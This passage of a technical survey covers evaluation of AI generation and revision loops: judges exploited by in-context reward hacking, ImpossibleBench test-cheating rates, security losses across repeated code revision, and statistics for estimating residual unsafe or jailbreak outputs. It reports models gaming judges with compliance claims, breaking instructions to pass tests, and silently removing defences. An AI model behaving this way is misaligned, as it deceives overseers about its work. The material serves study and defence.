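The clearest sign of in-context reward hacking is a growing gap between the judge's scores and human scores. Human scores are expensive, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family instead. The paper studies training, but an operator could apply its method to a sample of drafts from each round of a live loop. Both judges grade the same drafts against a list of criteria. The operator then tracks how far apart their scores are and what share of the criteria the first judge marks as met but the second rejects. If both numbers rise from round to round, the drafts are probably fitting the first judge's errors. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so people should still label some of the drafts.

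Drafts may also start to include text aimed at the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly added statements that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the required explanation was missing. The judge could give these answers high scores, but the scores fell when a model regraded them with instructions not to reward such statements. An operator can find many cases by searching for phrases that assert correctness or compliance.

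A phrase search won't find subtler changes. Wahi describes a production system for finding defects. An automatic change to its prompt led it to use wording that was more likely to pass its judge's check. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of its defect reports didn't change. Because the prompt was stored, the change affected every later request, whereas a similar fault in a single conversation might have spoiled only one answer.

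### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to keep the judge's context separate from the author's. The judge should see the request, the criteria and the current draft, but not the earlier drafts, its own past scores or the advice it gave. The offline judge in the essay experiment worked this way, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Separation doesn't remove every error. The reviewer in *Review Arcade* also saw only the current version, and it still slightly rewarded cosmetic edits.

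A held-out judge, whose feedback never reaches the author, can show how much of a gain is specific to the judge inside the loop. In *AppliedScientist*, the held-out judge confirmed a little over half of the gain. The rest wasn't necessarily false, because the two judges may use their scales differently. If the operator uses the held-out judge to choose which draft to return, that judge becomes part of the loop, and the operator needs another independent measure.

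Operators should also test a held-out judge on examples they didn't use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set.

The evidence for a cap on rounds is weaker. A cap of one or two rounds would have sacrificed little quality in the GPT-3.5 essay loop, where the human scores on most criteria stopped improving after the first round. It would have helped less with the wrong tests in *COBALT*, since most models had their largest losses in the first revision.

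In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how repeated attempts affect cheating. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass the tests only by breaking its instructions. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. A limit of one submission would therefore have prevented only about an eighth of the cheating.

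Giving the models a way to stop worked better for some of them. Zhong and colleagues let the model end the task and ask for human help if it found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so an operator has to test the option on the model they plan to use, and also needs someone to answer the requests for help.

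Developers who can train the model can also include wrong test results in its training examples. Chen and colleagues did this with two small models. For the one based on Qwen3-8B, the number of revisions that showed reward hacking fell from 855 to 85. After eight rounds with wrong tests, it solved 50.5% of the problems, compared with 41.4% for the same model without this training. But it did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, apparently because it had also become more reluctant to act on correct feedback.

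## Repeated revision of code and the loss of security

Code is a useful test of revision loops because developers already revise it in many rounds. According to *FeatureArc* (2026), they have begun to delegate successive extensions of a feature to an agent without checking the code in between, so each extension inherits any errors the agent missed. Security flaws in code are also easier to count than harm in ordinary text. Testers can confirm many flaws by attacking the program. They can also scan thousands of versions with little effort using a static analyser, which searches source code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

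Scanner counts are less reliable than they appear. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two popular scanners with human-checked labels on 1,080 samples of AI-written code. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the true share of 61%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. It classified only 65% of individual samples correctly. CodeQL classified 61% correctly, no better than calling every sample secure.

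### Ten rounds of revision on secure programs

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs for security-critical jobs such as storing passwords and building database queries. Analysers and expert reviewers had found no flaws in them. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, with no human involved between rounds. The researchers checked all 400 revised versions with analysers and by hand:

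| Prompt asked for | Flaws | Critical flaws | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30%) |
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (43%) |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 | Input validation (30%) |
| Security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21%) |

Prompts to improve efficiency led to fewer flaws than prompts to add features, but more of those flaws were critical. In the first round of one series of efficiency revisions, GPT-4o removed a bounds check, which stops a program from writing outside its allotted memory. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager with several serious flaws. When prompted to improve security, it often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own code or used them incorrectly.

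The average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. These averages seem to conflict with the reported total of 387 flaws in 400 versions, which is about one per version. The figures fit if the total includes each flaw once per chain, while the averages include it in every round it survives. Each chain would then have produced about ten different flaws, with about six still present at the end. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't explain how flaws were counted.

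The best-known result, a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, appears in the abstract without a baseline and can't be checked. The baseline could be the first round, but the paper doesn't list critical flaws by round. It can't be the original programs, because they had no known flaws and a percentage rise from zero is undefined. One of the paper's effect sizes is also inconsistent. The text reports that the round number explains 42% of the variation in flaws, but the sums in the appendix give 59%.

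The individual cases make it credible that revision introduced flaws. But the study could only find that security stayed the same or got worse, because it started with programs that had no known flaws. The starting point also affects the results when models revise their answers to harmful requests.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) started with programs that already had flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services and repaired them for up to five rounds, using error messages from a scanner. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first drafts to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6%. The dip may mean little, because files that passed every check left the loop and the later averages cover only the remaining files.

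The code improved on average, but in 24.8% of revisions at least one check that had passed now failed. Excluding checks that passed for one part of a file and failed for another lowers this figure to 5.2%. Revisions that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. About 37% of the broken checks passed again later. Agyekum and Santos recommend a limit of three rounds, and Shukla and colleagues recommend the same limit for rounds without human review.

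### How a clean scan can hide a loss

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *COBALT*, reports a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs. Each model revised every program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of prompt, which gave 96 chains per model. At the end, 43.7% of the GPT-4o chains had more Semgrep alerts than the original program. The share was 52.8% when the prompts asked for features and 28.6% when they asked for better security. These last two figures can't be exact shares of the 24 chains the design implies for each kind of prompt, since they would equal 12.7 and 6.9 chains.

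The 43.7% figure includes minor alerts. When the researchers tested other models and counted only critical and high-severity alerts, 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3.

An obvious safeguard is a gate that scans every revision and rejects any that adds alerts. To find losses that the scanner missed, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review the programs before and after revision. They tested several safeguards with GPT-5-Nano and measured hidden degradation, the share of chains in which this reviewer found more security problems at the end than at the start:

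| Safeguard | Chains with more serious Semgrep alerts | Chains with hidden degradation | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Static-analysis gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests and static-analysis gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full method, with protected elements | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

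In one example, the model was asked to "simplify the code" and deleted `validate_user_input`, a function that checked users' text before it reached a database. The remaining code still kept that text separate from the database command, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a new flaw. Analysers mostly look for dangerous code, and here the problem was a missing check. With no new alerts, the gate would have accepted the change. The program may not have been exploitable yet, but it had lost a layer of defence, and the next round would start from the weaker version.

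This explains why a gate can miss hidden losses, but not why they would become more common. Redrawing rejected revisions can make them more common, but the effect here is far too small to explain the rise from 12.5% to 20.8%. For example, if 20% of revisions add a visible flaw and 10% a hidden one, a gate that rejects and redraws the visible ones raises the hidden share to 10/80, or 12.5%. But without a safeguard, only 3.8% of rounds added serious alerts, so redrawing could have increased hidden losses by only about 4% in relative terms.

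In Chen and colleagues' data, the model changed about as many lines with the gate as without it. This doesn't support their suggestion that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts larger rewrites. The model may instead have learned to clear alerts without fixing the flaws, which would be in-context reward hacking.

The rise could also be chance. The percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96, and a gap this large would appear more than one time in ten even if the gate had no effect. Requiring only tests or only a clean scan gave more than 20%, but requiring both gave 12.5%, the same as no safeguard, which would be odd if either safeguard were harmful. The stronger finding is that the gate eliminated growth in serious alerts but showed no sign of reducing hidden losses.

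Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found a similar gap between alerts and security. They gave scanner findings to three models and judged the resulting Python programs by other means. On a benchmark designed to trigger scanner alerts, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The share that worked and were secure according to a model judge rose significantly in only two. In the better of these, which used a repair loop with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the alert-free share rose by 44 percentage points and the share judged secure rose by 14.

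On another benchmark, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working programs that failed security tests. Scanner feedback can also break a program. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed a network setting because a scanner flagged it, even though the specification required the setting and their instructions in the prompt were to put the task first.

### Protecting defences and rolling back

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to list a program's defences before each revision and reject any change that removes an important one:

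1. Software searches the code for elements to protect. It looks for functions with names such as `validate` or `sanitize`, for checks that sit between user input and a dangerous operation, and for known defensive patterns. It also applies rules for the type of task, such as a rule that every database query must keep user input separate from the command.
2. The model receives the requested change, the protected elements and lessons from earlier rejections, and writes a revision.
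3. The software runs four checks. All tests must pass, serious Semgrep alerts must not increase, the numbers of added and deleted lines must stay within limits, and the important protected elements must still be there.
4. If the revision fails, the model usually gets a report of the reason and tries again. Losing a critical element leads to immediate rejection.
5. If no attempt succeeds, the software rolls back to the last accepted version and moves on to the next requested change.

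*Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that coding agents' patches often include unnecessary or unsafe restructuring. The limit on changed lines addresses this problem. When the model has a good reason to restructure a protected check, it can request that the protection be moved to the new code. The software then verifies that the replacement covers everything the old check did.

With the full method, hidden degradation fell to 2.1% (two of 96 chains). The difference from the 12 chains without a safeguard is unlikely to be due to chance. Fewer changes can't explain it either, since the model still changed 81% as many lines. But the loop completed only 77% of the requested changes (66% without the lessons from earlier failures), so an operator has to decide what to do with the rest.

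The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the protected elements. Chen and colleagues also ran the method with some parts switched off, but didn't report hidden degradation for those versions. The closest comparison is the gate that combined tests and static analysis, at 12.5%, but the full method differs from it in the line limits and the feedback from failures as well as the protected elements.

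The 2.1% figure also depends on a single AI model as the reviewer. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that such reviewers' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and context. Comparing each program with its original removes part of a reviewer's consistent bias, but not its random variation. Chen and colleagues do not report repeat reviews of unchanged programs, which would have measured that variation.

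They also report 100% "safety monotonicity", meaning that no round increased the number of serious Semgrep alerts. The gate guarantees this result because it rejects any revision that would increase the number. A loop that rejected every revision would also score 100%, and the plain static-analysis gate did so despite its 20.8% hidden degradation. The score confirms that the gate enforced its rule on alerts, but the model could still have replaced one serious flaw with another or removed a defence that no scanner rule covers.

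Checks on protected elements can miss changes too. If the software checks only a function's name and inputs, the model could delete the code inside the function and still pass. A test that submits invalid input and checks that it is rejected would catch this. Operators can add such tests for each important defence even if they don't adopt the rest of the method.

### Tests on newer coding agents

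No one appears to have repeated the ten-round experiments with a leading coding agent from 2026. The closest test covers a single step, but it shows how security losses could build up over several. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair had the same missing code for the agent to fill in, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task than in the other. The researchers then ran the completed code on an input known to trigger the flaw.

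Sun and colleagues found that all five agents they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw 91% of the time with secure examples and 42% of the time with insecure ones. The average gap across the five agents was 35 percentage points. A warning about existing bugs or a general security reminder narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If a revision loop accepts a weakened check in one round, the agent may therefore copy the weakness in later rounds, but Sun and colleagues have left testing this to future work.

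Older models did better in a simpler test. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models either a flawed function or its corrected version and found no significant difference in how often they reproduced the flaw. An agent that must rely on a whole project's code may be more likely to copy from it.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. But without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in only 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate review step could therefore catch many flaws, although the researchers didn't measure how often it would wrongly flag secure code.

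Other tests suggest that long chains of changes are still a problem. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), models wrote correct and secure code less often when a task was spread over several turns. Agents did better than the underlying models on single-turn tasks but worse on multi-turn ones. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), 15 coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and complexity became more concentrated in 77% of the runs. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the agents' initial code but didn't slow the later decline in quality. That benchmark doesn't measure security, but Shukla and colleagues found about 14% more flaws for every 10% increase in complexity.

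Evidence from real projects is more reassuring. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' proposed changes to existing code and found that security alerts were fairly rare and mostly unchanged. But a count of alerts would miss a deleted validation function. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 170 cases in which agents' code passed the basic checks but failed to achieve its security purpose. In 52 cases, the repair itself added a flaw, such as a password or signing key written directly into the code. Since all 170 were failures, they don't show how often repairs go wrong.

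An operator can measure the rate at which repeated revision weakens security by running the agent on programs with known defences, for as many rounds as it will run in production. After each round, testers should attack the program and check every defence against the original version, because comparing it only with the previous round can miss a gradual loss.

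## Measuring the unsafe outputs that remain

Redraw loops, best-of-n, revision loops and agent loops fail in different ways, but an operator can test them all by the same method:

1. Write down what counts as unsafe before looking at any outputs.
2. Collect one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks.
3. Run the full loop several times on each prompt, with the settings that users will get.
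4. Label the outputs with an evaluator that the loop doesn't use, and have people check a sample of the labels.
5. Report the unsafe, refused and helpful shares together, separately for each set of prompts.

### Setting up the test

Testers can mean different things when they say an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, distinguish an answer that doesn't refuse, one that breaks a policy and one that gives useful help towards a prohibited goal. For example, malware that doesn't run breaks most policies but gives no useful help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted such answers as harmful if the model had tried to comply, whereas a test of useful help would count them as safe. Either definition can be reasonable, but rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

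The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to keep test conditions close to real use. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard tests, but this advice applies to both. For a loop, matching real use means testing with the same number of candidates, temperature, limit on rounds and fallback models as the deployed system. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour. In a best-of-n loop, it would also make the candidates nearly identical, leaving the reward model almost nothing to choose between.

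Ordinary prompts and attacks need separate results because a pooled rate depends on how the tester mixes them. If a loop produces unsafe outputs on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of attacks, the pooled rate is about 5% when half the prompts are attacks and about 0.2% when 1% are.

Harmless prompts also show what a safety gain costs. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a filter on the user's prompt. A third version, with two thresholds, also reviewed the output for 8.1% of prompts:

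| Version | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Prompt filter with some output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The plain prompt filter scores best in the first column, but it refused nine times as many harmless prompts as the unfiltered model did. The first column also doesn't measure the rate of unsafe outputs, since a model can give a harmless answer to a harmful request. With its thresholds tuned jointly, the third version did slightly better than a retuned single filter on the evaluation prompts, but this advantage was not consistent on prompts held out from the tuning. Operators should therefore tune a loop on one set of prompts and test it on another.

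### Why the loop's own filter can't be the judge

A tester who counts unsafe answers with the same filter the loop uses will find none, because the loop returns only answers that the filter accepts. If the filter's verdicts vary at random, it may flag a few answers, but the count then measures the filter's inconsistency. Wachi and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering with Llama Guard and labelling with the HarmBench classifier.

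A separate evaluator can still miss the same unsafe answers as the filter. Suppose each misses 10% of unsafe answers. If their misses are independent, the evaluator catches 90% of the unsafe answers that got past the filter. If their misses have a correlation of 0.60, as the errors of Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges did, it catches only 36%. An operator can't learn this catch rate from the evaluator's accuracy on a public benchmark and has to measure it on answers that have already passed through the loop.

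A safety judge can also become less accurate when the style of the outputs changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that such a change could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Selection by a reward model or several rounds of revision may well change the style in this way.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a worse result for answers to attacks. The researchers compared human labels for 6,642 answers with the verdicts of four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

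This probably overstates how badly the judges would do on a loop's full output. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) were harmful, but its text gives the share as 78%, apparently because it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The sample shows how often StrongREJECT's flags are false, but not how many unsafe answers StrongREJECT misses.

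### Unsafe per request and unsafe per answer

The residual unsafe rate is the percentage of returned answers that are unsafe, so it excludes requests on which the loop abstains. If a loop receives 1,000 requests, abstains on 200 and returns 8 unsafe answers, its residual unsafe rate is 1.0% (8 of 800), although 0.8% of all requests received an unsafe answer. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists mixing different notions of performance among the common faults in benchmark reports, and this mistake is easy to make when a loop abstains.

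The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose the operator makes the checker stricter, and it rejects many more safe answers but only a few more unsafe ones:

| Checker | Abstentions | Unsafe answers | Unsafe per request | Unsafe per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Stricter | 600 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.25% |

The rate per request is the one to use for estimating the total harm from a given amount of traffic, and the rate per answer is the one to use for deciding how far to trust an answer. If users resend their requests after an abstention, the rate per original request will underestimate the harm, because some of the repeats will get unsafe answers.

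The rate per answer also depends on which part of the system refuses. If the generator had written the 200 refusals itself and the checker had accepted them, they would count as safe answers, and the rate would be 0.8% instead of 1.0%, though users would notice no difference. The clearest report puts both kinds of refusal in one category and gives counts for all the outcomes, such as 8 unsafe, 200 refused, 730 helpful and 62 safe but useless, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

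### Correcting for the evaluator's mistakes

Even a good evaluator can badly distort a low rate of unsafe outputs. Suppose that 0.5% of a loop's answers are unsafe, and that the evaluator catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 50 are unsafe, and the evaluator catches 45 of them but also flags about 100 of the 9,950 safe answers. The reported rate is therefore about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false. Even if none of the loop's answers were unsafe, the reported rate would be about 1%.

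Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for a failure rate:

$$u = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Here $u$ is the corrected unsafe rate, $p$ is the share of answers that the evaluator flags, $t$ is the share of unsafe answers it catches, and $f$ is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. In the example, $(0.01445 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01)$ gives 0.5%, the true unsafe rate.

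The operator has to estimate $t$ and $f$ from human labels, and at low rates a small error in $f$ ruins the result. If $f$ is really 1% but the estimate is 1.3%, the corrected rate is 0.16%. If the estimate is 1.5%, the corrected rate is negative. Lee and colleagues derive the approximate standard error:

$$\frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-u)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+u^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}}$$

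where $n$ is the number of answers that the evaluator labels, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers with human labels. With 10,000 answers in the test and human labels on 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe ones, the standard error is 0.38 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.2%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from $f$, so labelling more answers with the evaluator would hardly help.

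In this case, the operator would get a better estimate without the evaluator, because human labels on 1,000 randomly chosen answers would give a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The correction is more useful when unsafe answers are common, as in a test made up of attacks.

The evaluator can still save work when unsafe answers are rare, if people check everything it flags. In the example, that takes about 145 human labels, confirms 45 unsafe answers and removes the false flags. The true rate for the test is then at least 0.45%. The other five unsafe answers are among the 9,855 that the evaluator didn't flag, and putting an upper limit on their number requires estimating a rate too low to observe.

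Often the operator only needs to show that the rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the share of outputs the evaluator flags, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the evaluator. With the numbers above, a limit of 1% on the true rate corresponds to 1.89% flagged. To keep the chance of approving a system with a true rate of 1% to about 5%, the operator has to require a flagged share below 1.33%. The loop's flagged share is 1.445%, so it fails, although its true rate is half the limit. If the operator knew $t$ and $f$ exactly, the requirement would be 1.67% and the loop would pass.

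### When the verdict changes from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often repeated runs change the verdict on a prompt. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at several temperatures, with five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in sampling) at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts for which the five answers didn't all get the same label:

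| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the prompts.

Some verdicts changed because the judge, Claude, labelled identical answers differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, and Claude's labels differed on nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 changed verdicts at temperature 0 were therefore judge noise. For Llama, this happened on only one of 643 such prompts. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Labelling the same saved outputs twice is an easy way to measure this noise.

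Many of the changes were also between a refusal and partial help. Across all temperatures, the verdict changed on 24.9% of prompts on average. When Larsen used only two categories, the share fell to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal. These tests all used single answers from small models, so they don't show how stable a loop built on a current model would be.

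A tester measuring residual risk should record the share of unsafe runs for each prompt and average those shares. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because the majority label then matches that of a larger sample about 95% of the time for Llama, but the majority label is a poor target for measuring residual risk. If a prompt leads to an unsafe answer in two runs out of five, the majority label is "safe", but 40% of the people who send it get an unsafe answer.

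Repeats also compete with new prompts for the same budget. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the average with $N$ prompts and $K$ runs of each is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ the average variance between runs of one prompt. For a fixed total of $NK$ runs, the estimate is most precise with one run of each of as many prompts as possible. A few repeats are still worthwhile, because they show which prompts are sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe.

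### Counting success over many attempts

Attackers can repeat a request, so a test on attacks should also measure how the risk grows with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three evaluators found a success. They then drew 100 answers to each request and counted the requests with at least one success:

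| Method of evaluation | Requests with a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual reading | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and some of the answers it counted were incoherent. In another experiment by the same team, attacks that first translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% according to Qwen3. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers examined, the model had only translated the request back into English. In a similar comparison in *PandaGuard* (2025), a keyword judge agreed with model judges barely more often than by chance.

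The 42% rests on one author's subjective judgement, with no formal labelling procedure, so it isn't a precise benchmark for the other methods. But it suggests that repeated requests drew harmful answers from a model that had refused every request once. It also isn't the unsafe-output rate for a loop that draws 100 candidates and returns one. For such a loop, a tester should count one output per run, then report how many attack prompts have produced an unsafe output after 1, 10 and 100 runs.

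False alarms accumulate over these runs. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an evaluator with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if every answer were safe. After 100 attempts, the figure is 63%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an apparent case of this with a jailbreak method that samples up to 10,000 answers to slightly altered prompts. In one comparison, the method had the highest success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, so that people can check whether any is really harmful.

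### Comparing the loop with a single answer

To find out whether a loop helps, the operator should run it and the plain generator on the same prompts. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the single answer is unsafe 40 times and the loop's answer 25 times, with both unsafe on 20 prompts. The loop then gives a safe answer on 20 prompts where the single answer was unsafe, and an unsafe answer on 5 where it was safe. If the operator treats the two results as independent samples, the reduction is 1.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 3.1, which includes zero. Using the difference on each prompt, as Miller recommends, narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 2.5.

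In an example with 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows the standard error falling from 4% to between 1% and 2% when testers pair the results and average over repeated answers. In most loops, the baseline requires no extra generation, because the first candidate or first draft is already a single answer. The comparison should include prompts on which the loop abstained, with abstention as a separate outcome. Otherwise the loop could look safer just because it skipped the hardest prompts. The 5 spoiled prompts are also worth reading in full because they show how the loop does harm.

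Outputs from repeated runs of the same prompt are correlated, so treating them as independent understates the margin of error. If a tester runs 200 prompts ten times each, and two always produce an unsafe answer while the rest never do, the rate is 1%. Treating the 2,000 outputs as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 1.4. The simplest solution is to average the runs for each prompt and calculate the interval from those averages. Results from attack prompts written from the same template should also be averaged together. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

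*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, combines this adjustment with the correction for evaluator error. Adapted to a loop, the method is:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all the runs of each prompt together.
2. Calculate the share of outputs that the evaluator flagged.
3. Draw new values for the evaluator's catch rate and false alarm rate, to reflect the limited number of human labels behind them.
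4. Apply the correction.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The comparison can still go wrong if the operator uses the same error rates for both systems. Suppose a loop halves the unsafe rate from 2% to 1%, but its reward model scores long, detailed answers higher, and the evaluator wrongly flags those as unsafe 3% of the time instead of 1%. If the operator assumes a 1% false alarm rate for both, the corrected rates are 2% for the single answer and 3.2% for the loop, and the operator would discard the loop even though it reduces unsafe outputs.

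Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data when comparing the accuracy of two models on biology questions. For one of the judges, the gap between catch rate and false alarm rate, which would be 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each system before trusting a corrected comparison. For a loop, that means collecting human labels on both its outputs and the single answers, mixed together so that the labellers can't tell which is which.

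## Estimating rates too low to observe in a test

A good loop may produce no unsafe outputs in any test of practical size, but a popular service built on it can return several a day. To estimate such a low rate, the operator has to extrapolate from prompts, answers or probabilities that a test can measure.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose each output is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ outputs are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

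$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no unsafe output, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean test less than 5% of the time. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. If the test is to allow for one unsafe output, the same bound takes about 474,000.

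For a service that answers a million requests a day, a bound of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 unsafe answers a day, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to ten. At a rate of one in a million, the service would return one unsafe answer a day on average, and 63% of days would have at least one. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take three million trials with no unsafe answers.

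Measuring a rate takes even more trials than bounding it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. Someone also has to label the outputs, and if the evaluator catches only half of the unsafe ones, the bound on the rate doubles.

### Why the average rate isn't enough

The rule of three bounds the average rate over the requests in the test. It doesn't show what happens when people send the same prompt many times, because that depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. In each column of this table, the average rate for a single try is 0.5%:

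| Tries per prompt | Every prompt has a 0.5% risk | 1% of prompts have a 50% risk, the rest none | Risk varies widely between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.0% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1.0% | 46% |

The figures are the share of prompts that have produced at least one unsafe answer. A tester who sends each prompt once can't tell the three systems apart. In the first system, no prompts are especially bad, and anyone who keeps trying will almost certainly get an unsafe answer. In the second, the operator could remove all the risk by finding and blocking a few prompts.

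The last column is closest to what researchers have measured. More than half of its prompts have a risk below 1 in 10,000, so they look safe in a test with 100 tries each, but some of them fail later.

### Where the power laws come from

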